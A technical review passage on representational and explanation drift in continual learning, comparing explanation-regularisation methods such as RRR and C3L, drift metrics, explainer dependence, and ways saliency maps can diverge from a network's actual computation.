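In animals, a neuron's response to the same place or smell can change over days and weeks while behaviour stays the same. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, define representational drift as a cumulative change in how a network represents a task, without a change in performance. They argue that drift is a by-product of learning, not a solution to forgetting. In artificial networks, they expect it only under methods that do not explicitly prevent the weights from changing.

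In August 2026, Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested what happens when training suppresses this drift. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, with a replay buffer of 300 images per class. Under plain replay, accuracy on the first task stayed high while the internal activations for its images drifted steadily. The researchers then added a penalty on that drift:

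$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \lambda\,\Big\langle d\big(r^{\ell}_\theta(x),\, r^{\ell}_1(x)\big)\Big\rangle_{x,\,\ell}.$$

Here $r^{\ell}_1(x)$ is the network's activations at stage $\ell$ for image $x$ just after the first task, and $r^{\ell}_\theta(x)$ is its current activations at that stage for the same image. The distance $d$ is their mean squared difference, scaled by the size of the original activations. The angle brackets mean an average over a fixed set of first-task images and the last two of the network's four stages.

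As $\lambda$ increased, drift fell and accuracy on the first task held steady, but the network reached lower accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin trained ten networks for each condition, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single run.

RRR probably does less harm than Si and Qin's penalty, because it constrains the model much less. The last two stages of a ResNet-18 produce about 75,000 activations for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, whereas a Grad-CAM map has 49 numbers. RRR also doesn't penalize some kinds of drift that Si and Qin's method does. In a ResNet-18, the Grad-CAM map is a sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by a classifier weight. If the plumage feature moves to a different channel and the classifier's weight moves with it, the activations change but the saliency map stays the same.

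Much of the drift under replay may be of this harmless kind. Si and Qin measured how well training preserved the pattern of similarities between the network's activations for different first-task images, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. After 19 further tasks, the network's last three stages still scored about 0.68 to 0.80, although the activations had changed substantially. Si and Qin also note that another form of anchoring might suppress drift with less harm to new learning, and that they tested only networks that were given the task identity. Their experiment shows that anchoring can impair new learning, but it does not show how much an explanation penalty would impair it.

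### C3L and targets from outside the network

Elisha and colleagues propose to break the loop with targets that do not come from the network. Their method, Concept-Consistent Continual Learning (C3L), prepares the targets in advance:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing".
2. An optional filter removes poor attributes, such as those that appear in fewer than 15 per cent of a class's validation images.
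3. SAM 3, a segmentation model that finds regions matching a written description, locates the attributes in each stored photograph. The regions it finds with a confidence of at least 0.3 together form the concept mask.

During later tasks, C3L computes an LRP map for each stored photograph and adds two terms to the usual label loss. The first rewards relevance inside the concept mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\text{BCE}\big(S_x\odot M_x,\; M_x\big).$$

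$S_x$ is the LRP map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $M_x$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and $m$ is the number of stored photographs. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which here equals $-\log S$ for a pixel inside the mask and zero for one outside. A beak pixel with relevance 0.9 therefore adds about 0.1, and one with relevance 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The other term keeps the pattern of relevance outside the mask close to the pattern at the time of storage:

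$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stab}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\left(1-\frac{\big\langle S_x\odot B_x,\; S^{\text{ref}}_x\odot B_x\big\rangle}{\lVert S_x\odot B_x\rVert_2\,\lVert S^{\text{ref}}_x\odot B_x\rVert_2+\epsilon}\right).$$

$B_x$ is the background mask, $1-M_x$, and $S^{\text{ref}}_x$ is the network's own stored map. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two background patterns, with a small $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The penalty therefore allows background relevance to shrink evenly but rises if relevance moves from the leaves to the sky. Elisha and colleagues chose not to push all background relevance to zero because the language model may have missed a useful part of the bird and because context can help recognition.

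Neither term directly reduces reliance on the background. For that, Elisha and colleagues appeal to the conservation of relevance in LRP. If $f$ is the class score and $\rho$ is the share of relevance inside the concept mask, then

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}} S_x(i) \approx f\,(1-\rho).$$

Suppose the warbler score is 1.0 and the relevance assigned to the bird's attributes rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The relevance assigned to the background then has to fall from 0.7 to 0.2, unless the score grows. Elisha and colleagues call this the crowding-out effect.

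They describe it as a hypothesis about the mechanism, not a guarantee, because conservation is only approximate, relevance can be negative and the concept loss uses rescaled maps. Because of the rescaling, a map with a value of 1 everywhere except for a single background pixel at 0 would have a concept loss of zero, even though most of its relevance could lie on the leaves. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the background actually loses relevance.

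### What the experiments found

On CUB-200 with a ResNet-18, C3L reached 79.73 per cent accuracy with 5.32 points of forgetting, compared with 72.21 per cent and 9.10 points for RRR. Only about one point of the accuracy gain came from the choice of explainer, since RRR with LRP maps reached 73.25 per cent. On the other four benchmarks, C3L beat that version of RRR by 3 to 5 points.

Elisha and colleagues removed each term in turn, using a vision transformer. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

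| | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full C3L | 82.74 | 83.65 |
| Without the background term | 78.94 | 78.42 |
| Without the concept term | 77.12 | 73.74 |
| Without either term | 72.27 | 70.92 |

Both terms helped, and the concept term mattered more, especially on the bird images. But the second row complicates the claim that C3L does better because it breaks the loop. With the concept term alone, all the targets came from outside the network, and accuracy was about the same as for RRR with the same explainer (79.48 per cent on ImageNet-R and 78.09 per cent on CUB-200). C3L was more accurate than RRR only when it also used the background term, which relies on the network's own stored map.

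Several other variations affected accuracy less. With an older segmentation method, C3L scored 81.98 per cent on ImageNet-R, although in a separate test on bird photographs that method found only 59 per cent of the longer attribute descriptions, compared with 86 per cent for SAM 3. Leaving out the attribute filter lowered accuracy on CUB-200 by about one point. With Grad-CAM in place of LRP, C3L still reached 80.92 per cent on ImageNet-R. Grad-CAM doesn't generally conserve relevance, so most of C3L's benefit does not seem to depend on conserving it.

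Elisha and colleagues tested that argument by tracking relevance on test photographs from the first bird task. The table shows the share of the class score that LRP assigned to each region.

| After task | Concept regions | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

These photographs were not in the buffer, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.72 shows that the network had not simply memorised where to place relevance in stored images. The fall in the background share from 0.46 to 0.28 adds little, because the two shares have to add up to about 1. Elisha and colleagues report no class scores for this test, and if the scores grew by more than about 64 per cent, the absolute amount of background relevance did not fall. "Background" here means everything outside the located attributes, which can include parts of the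 bird that the language model didn't list. The same measurements for RRR, or for C3L without the concept term, would show how much of the shift the concept term caused.

Elisha and colleagues also found that C3L's maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the birds in CUB-200 better than RRR's did. With a ResNet-18, the overlap was 58.8 per cent for C3L and 52.6 per cent for RRR, and the share of pixels on the correct side of the outline was 80.0 per cent for C3L and 66.9 per cent for RRR. Since C3L trains the network to place relevance on parts of the bird, these scores partly measure how well the training worked. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is "partly expected by design" and point to their accuracy tests with spurious cues as separate evidence. The outline comparison is still partly independent of the training, because it used Grad-CAM maps and C3L trained on LRP maps.

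### Correcting reasons with outside knowledge

RRR preserves the reasons a network has learned on its own, while C3L specifies which parts of the input the network should use. Comparing them therefore tests both a way of preventing drift and the effect of adding new information about each class.

The new information clearly matters. When Elisha and colleagues applied the concept loss to all training images instead of only the stored ones, the ResNet-18 reached 83.91 per cent on CUB-200, compared with 83.04 per cent for joint training. Joint training is normally the upper limit for continual learning, so a method that only prevented forgetting should not exceed it. Elisha and colleagues explain that joint training had no attributes to learn from. They do not report a joint training run with the same concept loss, which would show how much of C3L's gain comes from better evidence and how much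 from less forgetting.

A version of C3L with no stored images supports the same conclusion. It trained only on the current task, rewarding relevance on the attributes and penalising it elsewhere. On CUB-200 it reached 80.94 per cent with the transformer, 10 points above plain replay with 1,000 stored images. It never compared an old image's map with anything, so its advantage can't come from keeping old explanations stable. Learning from good evidence from the start may make a network less prone to forgetting.

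To address the concern that C3L borrows the abilities of large pretrained models, Elisha and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on PartImageNet, using the dataset's human part markings as the concept masks. Accuracy was 58.83 per cent, almost the same as with the automatic masks (59.12) and well above RRR (51.34). So C3L doesn't need a language model or SAM 3, but it still needs outside knowledge of which parts are relevant, whether from people or from another model.

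In another control, SAM 3 outlined the whole object instead of its attributes. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, averaged over all stages of training, fell from 83.92 to 81.06 per cent. RRR with the same explainer averaged 80.87, so outlining the whole object gave almost no advantage over RRR on this benchmark. The gain came from selecting which parts of the object to use. That selection reflects information from the language model about what identifies each class, although Elisha and colleagues argue that the masks supply only locations and that the network must still learn what to look for there. They add that giving the same guidance to other methods would amount to applying C3L to them.

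Elisha and colleagues report gaps in that knowledge. The language model sometimes proposes attributes with no clear location, such as "graceful posture" or "natural habitat". SAM 3 misses features that cover less than 2 per cent of the image, such as the ring around a small bird's eye, which can be what distinguishes two similar species. Elisha and colleagues also list as limitations the extra computation needed to prepare the masks and the restriction to images.

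C3L also relies partly on the network's own earlier explanations, because its background term uses the stored map. Elisha and colleagues concede that a spurious cue already present at storage becomes weaker but does not disappear. If the network first learned to recognize warblers by the leaves, C3L lets the leaves lose relevance but preserves their pattern.

C3L's stored attributes can also go out of date, because it prepares them for each class in advance and does not revise them when similar classes arrive. If the list for "dog" includes "long muzzle", the concept loss continues to reward relevance on the muzzle after the network has been trained on wolves, which also have long muzzles. A longer list makes this less harmful, because it probably includes some features that wolves lack, but the loss still weights every attribute on the list equally.

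## Measuring how explanations drift

To test whether a method keeps a model's reasons stable, researchers need a number for how far its explanations have moved. That number depends on four choices: a set of inputs, an explainer, a baseline to compare with, and a distance between explanations. Write $P$ for the set of inputs, $E$ for the explainer, $f_t$ for the model after task $t$, $B(x)$ for the baseline explanation of input $x$ and $d$ for the distance. The average drift is then

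$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} d\big(E(f_t,x),\,B(x)\big).$$

The inputs have to stay the same throughout, or a change in the average might come from different images rather than a change in the network. They should also come from outside the replay buffer, since RRR trains the network to reproduce its earlier maps for buffered images. The explainer has to stay the same too. If it uses random samples, it needs either the same samples each time or enough of them to average out the noise.

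The baseline determines what the score measures. Comparing the model's current explanation map with its own earlier map measures how much the map has changed. Comparing it with the map from a model trained on all the data at once measures how far training in sequence has led to different explanations. Comparing it with a hand-drawn outline of the object measures whether the evidence lies on the object. A network that has always recognised warblers by the surrounding leaves may show no drift from its earlier maps, yet score badly against an outline of the bird.

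Si and Qin measured drift in a network's activations. This requires no explainer, but activations alone do not show which parts of the photograph a prediction depends on.

### The model's own past

Cai, Ling and colleagues, in *Is Our Continual Learner Reliable?*, introduced SHAP value consistency, which compares a network's current map for a test image with its map just after it learned the image's task. They estimate the SHAP values with expected gradients, a method that averages gradients along paths from reference images to the image in question. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and mark the top 30 per cent of values as important. The consistency between task $\tau$ and a later task $t$ is

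$$\text{SHAPC}_{\tau,t}(x) = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,M_\tau\cap M_t} e^{-|s_t(p)-s_\tau(p)|}}{\sum_{p\,\in\,M_\tau\cup M_t} e^{-|s_t(p)-s_\tau(p)|}},$$

where $s_t(p)$ is the rescaled SHAP value of pixel $p$ after task $t$, and $M_t$ is the set of important pixels at that stage.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, so three count as important. After the first task, they are A, B and C, with values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. After a later task, A has fallen to 0.5, B is still 0.8, C has risen to 1.0, and a fourth pixel, D, has risen from 0.3 to 0.7. The important pixels are now B, C and D. B and C belong to both sets and contribute $e^{0} + e^{-0.3} = 1.74$. All four pixels together contribute 3.02, so the consistency is 0.58. Without the exponential weights, it would be 2/4, or 0.5. The weights only range from 0.37 to 1, so the measure depends mostly on how much the two regions overlap.

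Unrelated maps overlap by chance. If two independent masks each cover a share $p$ of the image, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$. For masks that cover 30 per cent of the image, that is 18 per cent, so a consistency of 25 per cent is not far above chance.

Cai and colleagues tested nine methods with a ResNet-18, and the replay methods used a buffer of 500 images. The table shows accuracy and mean consistency, in per cent, for five of the methods. SI, like EWC, penalises changes in important weights. BFP allows old features to change as long as a linear transformation can relate them to the new ones.

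| | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: consistency | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 19.61 | 25.08 | 7.89 | 26.41 |
| SI | 19.45 | 23.03 | 6.68 | 33.50 |
| DER++ | 73.36 | 31.18 | 18.73 | 32.72 |
| iCaRL | 63.24 | 45.29 | 23.94 | 43.99 |
| BFP | 77.14 | 31.88 | 25.78 | 38.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the three of nine methods that forgot most severely, ending at about 20 per cent accuracy, also had the least stable maps, with a consistency of 23 to 27 per cent. Among the other six, iCaRL had the most stable maps, with a consistency of 45.29 per cent, but the lowest accuracy, at 63.24 per cent. BFP was more accurate, at 77.14 per cent, but its consistency was 31.88 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, SI had slightly more stable maps than DER++, although it classified only 6.68 per cent of the images correctly.

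Cai and colleagues attribute iCaRL's stability to distillation and to its choice of stored images, whose features are close to their class average. They suggest that iCaRL is less accurate because it learns the current task less well. BFP gives up some feature stability to learn new tasks better.

The researchers also measured how much consistency varies from image to image. They call this measure SHAPC-Var, although it is the standard deviation divided by the mean, not the variance. On CIFAR-10, DER++ and BFP had almost the same average consistency, but SHAPC-Var was 12.68 per cent for DER++ and 19.03 per cent for BFP. BFP therefore kept some maps much more stable than others, which the average does not show.

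The choice of threshold has a large effect on the scores. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL's consistency was 34.9 per cent with a threshold of 10 per cent, 43.3 with 30 and 54.5 with 50, so scores from studies with different thresholds are not comparable. iCaRL scored higher than BFP, and BFP higher than Learning without Forgetting, at all three thresholds. Cai and colleagues say they chose 30 per cent because it separates these methods most clearly, but in their results the gaps are widest at 10 per cent.

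Cai and colleagues recommend choosing the method with more stable attributions when two methods are about equally accurate. This is good advice only if the early attributions were sound. Elisha and colleagues object to using the network's own past map as a training target, and their objection applies equally to using that map to measure drift.

### From one checkpoint to the next

Some measures compare each saved version of a model, or checkpoint, with the one just before it. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn the distance $\Delta$ between two such explanations into a reliability score:

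$$\text{ERI-M} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

Identical explanations score 1. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.9868 with integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. That score corresponds to a distance $\Delta$ of about 0.013. With a distance such as L1, doubling every value in both maps would double $\Delta$, so a score near 1 can result from small values in the maps as well as from stable maps.

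Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can also miss slow drift. Suppose the bird's share of a warbler map falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in ten equal steps, while the leaves' share rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Each step has an L1 distance of 0.1 and a score of 0.91, but the distance between the first and last maps is 1.0, which gives a score of 0.5. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing with the first map when they measured attention drift in vision transformers. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* instead proposes an index that relates each sudden change to the earlier history of the explanations.

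Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that always returned the same map would get a perfect score, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Some of their published results also need careful reading, because one distance in their main table is −0.2885, which is impossible under their definition, and their own explainer, MCIR, has zero drift by construction.

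In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) compared checkpoints to find when a text classifier's reasons settle. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs, or passes through the data. One task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar scored the importance of every token (a word or part of one) in the same 500 validation examples. Drift was 1 minus the rank correlation between the scores from successive epochs, so it depended only on the tokens' order of importance.

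The stabilisation point is the first epoch where the average of its drift and the next epoch's drift is no higher than the run's median drift. It was epoch 3 in every run, but the definition makes this almost inevitable. Suppose drift is 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 at epochs 2 to 5, so the median is 0.35. Epochs 2 and 3 average 0.5, which is too high, but epochs 3 and 4 average 0.35, so the stabilisation point is epoch 3. Any four steadily falling values give the same result, because the median of four values is the average of the middle two. The finding therefore fits a steady fall in drift but does not show that anything particular happened at epoch 3.

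In a further experiment, Dhayalkar gave 80 per cent of the training examples a marker word that matched their label, and gave the validation examples none. The marker's share of the total importance peaked near epoch 3, so the models appeared to rely on this shortcut most at about the time when the drift measure classed their evidence as stable. Validation accuracy at that epoch was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than without the markers, but the stabilisation point was the same. The shortcut was exposed by measuring the marker's importance separately, which was possible only because Dhayalkar had planted it.

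### A model trained on all the data at once

In *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024) measure drift against a second model with the same architecture, trained on the data of all tasks together. This offline model has no earlier tasks to forget, so their protocol, CLEX, treats its explanations as correct. The offline model can be used for evaluation but not as a training target.

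Their main measure, explanation drift or ED, compares the total positive attribution for a class:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(0,S_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(0,J_i)\right)^2.$$

$S_i$ and $J_i$ are the attributions of feature $i$ in the continual and offline models, and $K$ is the number of features. The formula doesn't account for where in the image the attribution falls. If one model's warbler map has 0.8 on the bird and 0.2 on the leaves, and the other's has 0.3 and 0.7, both totals are 1.0 and ED is zero. SHAP values also add up to the class score, measured from a reference level, so ED may partly reflect a change in the model's output. A network that has forgotten warblers will tend to have a low "warbler" score and little positive attribution.

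Cossu and colleagues therefore add a pooled version. It rescales each map to remove differences in overall strength, averages it over small blocks (such as four by four pixels), and takes the mean squared difference between corresponding blocks. This version does detect a shift from the bird to the leaves, and it makes networks easier to compare.

The researchers tested both measures on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and recordings of spoken commands, each split into five tasks of two classes. They used two explanation methods: DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, and a version of SHAP. After training on all five tasks, they explained 50 test examples from each of the first two classes.

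Replay usually brought explanations closer to those of the offline model, although its loss has no explanation term. When drift was pooled over four-by-four blocks (four time steps for sound), it was lower with plain replay than with ordinary sequential training in 21 of 24 comparisons. The effect was weakest on CIFAR-10, where replay lowered the first class's pooled SHAP drift from 0.28 to 0.26 but raised its DeepLIFT drift from 0.22 to 0.38. Replay raised accuracy on the same data from 19 to 51 per cent, but the network's explanation maps did not move much closer to the offline model's.

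The results on the spoken commands show how far explanations can differ between equally accurate models. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Training adjusts all its weights. The echo state network and the random oscillators network are also recurrent, but their recurrent weights are random and fixed, and only the output layer learns. All four networks in the table used plain replay. The drift values are for the pooled version, listed with the first class before the second.

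| | Accuracy, per cent | Drift, SHAP | Drift, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.68 |
| Echo state network | 94 | 0.08, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Random oscillators network | 93 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.14, 0.18 |
| Convolutional network | 92 | 0.11, 0.22 | 0.13, 0.14 |

The LSTM was almost as accurate as the others, but its maps differed much more from those of its offline counterpart. Cossu and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot be used as a proxy for explanation quality. The networks with fixed recurrent weights have an advantage in this test because training can change only their output layer. But the convolutional network, which is fully trained, also drifted less than the LSTM. Si and Qin report a similar result for recurrent networks trained with replay, in which the timing of units' responses was especially prone to drift.

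*A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that an LSTM's explanations drifted more with replay than without it, even though replay raised accuracy from about 20 per cent to 80–90 per cent. The 2024 results support the finding about drift only for SHAP. When drift was measured by total attribution, replay raised the LSTM's drift for the first class from 0.38 to 0.82 with SHAP but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.21 with DeepLIFT.

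CLEX lacks a control for random starting weights. Cossu and colleagues acknowledge that two offline models trained from different starting weights would also differ in their explanations, but they do not report by how much. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the LSTM's drift comes from continual learning and how much would appear between any two LSTMs.

The offline model's reasons may also be poor. In one version of ConCon, the network relied on spurious cues even when trained on all the tasks at once. A continual learner that matched this network's explanations would have shown no drift despite having learned the wrong rule.

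### Outlines drawn by people

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of a map falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it in their few-shot bird experiment, with the outlines that come with CUB-200. They define localisation accuracy as the share of test photographs with a hit, averaged over the eleven tasks, and calculate its backward transfer as they do for ordinary accuracy.

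Two further measures, precision and recall, combine hits with correct answers. Precision is the share of correct answers whose map peaked on the bird. Recall is the share of hits for which the network gave the right answer. The table gives backward transfer in points and all other figures in per cent.

| | Localisation at the end | Backward transfer | Precision: after own task | Precision: at the end | Recall: after own task | Recall: at the end |
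|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 54.0 | −17.4 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| Replay with RRR | 58.5 | −15.6 | 82.1 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| TOPIC | 72.7 | −0.9 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| TOPIC with RRR | 74.2 | −2.1 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 99.6 | 99.2 |

RRR raised final localisation in both cases, mostly by improving the maps when each task was first learned rather than by reducing later drift. Average localisation just after each task equals final localisation minus 10/11 of the backward transfer, which covers only the first ten of the eleven tasks. For plain replay this is 54.0 + 17.4 × 10/11, or 69.8 per cent, and with RRR it is 72.7. RRR therefore had 2.9 points of its final 4.5-point advantage before later training could change the maps. With TOPIC, RRR's advantage shrank from about 2.6 points just after each task to 1.5 at the end, because backward transfer was −2.1 with RRR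 and −0.9 without it.

Precision shows the same pattern, starting higher with RRR and then falling slightly more. It fell by 11.1 points under plain replay and 11.8 when RRR was added, and by 2.6 points under TOPIC and 3.7 when RRR was added. The differences are small, and the researchers give no standard deviations for them, so RRR may not have increased drift. But these figures offer little support for the claim that RRR keeps evidence from drifting. They fit better with the idea that RRR helps the network find the bird initially, perhaps by preserving useful features.

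The recall figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. At the end of training, TOPIC's map peaked on the bird in 72.7 per cent of photographs, and the network classified 97.4 per cent of those correctly. That implies an accuracy of at least 70 per cent across all the photographs, but the published final accuracy was 26.2 per cent. The pointing game weights tasks equally, while accuracy weights photographs equally, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Perhaps the pointing game counted an answer as correct if it was the best among the classes in the photograph's own task.

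Precision is also limited as a measure of drift because the set of correct answers changes during training. If a network forgets mainly the photographs whose maps peaked on the bird, precision falls even though no remaining map has moved. Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate drift with a single bird, but its prediction also became wrong under plain replay, so the example does not show a change in the evidence behind a correct answer. Even with RRR, the map strayed and the prediction was wrong after the fifth task, though both later recovered.

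The pointing game is a coarse test. Like the overlap measure that Liu and colleagues used for TASS, it cannot detect a switch from one part of the bird to another. It also misses a growing reliance on the leaves if the map still peaks on the bird. A point fixed at the centre of every photograph would probably hit many birds too, but the researchers do not report how many.

### The effect of the explainer

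In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer of each network for the first ten epochs and all layers for the next ten. They compared the explanation maps from epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so changes in the maps could not be due to changes in which images were classified correctly.

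The explainers were two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to weight each part of the map. The main measure of stability was the overlap between the two highlighted regions, each containing every point above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table also shows the correlation between the full maps.

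| | Overlap: LayerCAM | Overlap: Grad-CAM++ | Correlation: LayerCAM | Correlation: Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The most stable network, measured by overlap, was InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. The networks and images were the same, so the difference came from the explainer. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and explainer together. They compare claiming stability without naming the explainer to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

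The distance matters just as much. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap but the highest correlation under both explainers. One possible reason is that broad regions overlap easily. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80 per cent of an image have an expected overlap of 0.67, so a network with diffuse maps could score well on overlap even if the pattern inside them changed.

The reversal is less general than it appears from the averages. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes so that rare ones counted more, and tuberculosis, with 4 per cent of the test images, received more than half the total weight. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM was only 0.019, which they classify as negligible. Pneumonia was the only class for which the order of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 reversed. DenseNet201 was ahead under both explainers for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 was ahead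 under both for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The explainer mainly affected the size of the gaps. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++.

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections to their position:

- **One well-chosen explainer is enough.** They reply that there are no agreed rules for matching explainers to networks, and that InceptionV3 would pass a LayerCAM test and then look much less stable to a hospital that used Grad-CAM++.
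- **Changing explanations do not matter if accuracy holds.** They reply that doctors and regulators want explanations they can trust, and that a map which moves between correct answers undermines that trust.
- **Explainers measure different things, so they should disagree.** They largely accept this, and argue that it is exactly why a result from one explainer cannot support a general claim.

In answering the objection about accuracy, they claim more than their evidence supports. They take the shifts in the maps as a sign that the network reorganised its internal representations, but their main argument is that such shifts may come from the explainer instead. Telling these apart requires tests of the network's behaviour. Their practical proposals do not depend on which is true. They want papers on explanation stability to report results from at least two explainers with different mathematical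 foundations, and they want regulators to require manufacturers to name the explainer in a medical device and revalidate the device if they change the explainer.

In a larger study, *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between explainers. They tested 17 ways of adapting a model to unlabelled images after deployment, including a control with no adaptation, in 2,958 runs on microscope images of tissue. They compared explanation maps from before and after each adaptation using an index that averages six similarity measures, so it depends less on any one of them. The ranking of methods under integrated gradients correlated at 0.56 with the ranking under Grad-CAM and at 0.59 with the ranking under Grad-CAM++.

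These correlations are well above zero but still allow many differences in ranking. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, because four of the 17 conditions, including the control, did not change the network that produced the maps and had a perfect stability score of 1.000.

One of those four, T3A, replaces the templates the classifier uses for each class. Its maps did not change, but the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model separates the classes, fell by 0.134 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bahumanya and colleagues also counted 54 runs in which this measure held steady while the model's confidence became much less accurate. Of these, 51 used T3A or LAME, another method that left the maps unchanged.

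## How an explanation and the computation behind it can come apart

Explanation penalties and most drift measures use a saliency map as a proxy for the computation behind a prediction, but the map or the computation can change without the other.

### The same map for a different reason

In the small network from the worked example, the stored warbler photograph activates a plumage feature in the top-left cell and a foliage feature in the bottom-right cell. Suppose the photograph also has a watermark in the top-left corner, across the bird. Later training changes the early layers until the plumage feature responds to the watermark instead.

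On the stored photograph, that feature still has a 1 in the top-left cell. The weights are still 3.2 and 0.8, so the logit remains 1.0 and the Grad-CAM map has the same 0.8 on the bird and 0.2 on the leaves. RRR's penalty and DER++'s output penalty are therefore both zero. But with the watermark cropped out, the same warbler now scores 0.2 instead of 1.0. A gull over the sea, with the watermark in the corner, scores 0.8 for "warbler".

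The only change is in what activates the feature. The earlier layers determine this, and a Grad-CAM map does not show it. A finer map, such as a gradient or LRP map traced back to the pixels, could show that the evidence had moved from the feathers to the lettering. It would help less if the old and new evidence shared the same pixels, as the colour and texture of a wing do.

A feature could be active in the bird's cell because of a watermark elsewhere in the photograph, since units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 can respond to pixels far outside the square their cell covers.

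### A different map for the same predictions

A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show what this means for saliency maps. Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, and add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. Then

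$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i,$$

$$-\log \tilde p_i = -\log p_i,$$

$$\nabla_x (f_i+g) = \nabla_x f_i + \nabla_x g.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and the classification loss unchanged for every image, but changes the gradient of every logit by $\nabla_x g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, a logit's gradient map can look like almost anything without affecting any prediction. RRR is vulnerable to this problem because it computes Grad-CAM from the logit.

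Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They added the same term to every logit, and this term depended only on the top-left corner of the last feature maps. In their examples, Grad-CAM then highlighted that corner whether the image showed a football, a maze or a dog, although the network's probabilities had not changed. Lerma and Lucas contrast this misleading map with one that highlights a watermark a network uses to recognise horses, which correctly reveals a fault in that network.

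They also point out that the classification loss has no gradient with respect to the added term, so further training would not remove it. They think such a term could conceivably arise by accident.

An explanation penalty could encourage this. Suppose the small network has to distinguish warblers among leaves from finches at garden feeders, and has learned to do so by the leaves. The first row of the table shows its weights at that point. The second row adds 2.0 to both classes' plumage weights and subtracts 2.0 from both foliage weights. The last two columns show the "warbler" score minus the "finch" score for a warbler in each setting.

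| | Warbler weights: plumage, leaves | Finch weights: plumage, leaves | Warbler map: bird, leaves | Lead among leaves | Lead on a bare wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1.2, 2.8 | 2.0, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| After the shift | 3.2, 0.8 | 4.0, −1.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

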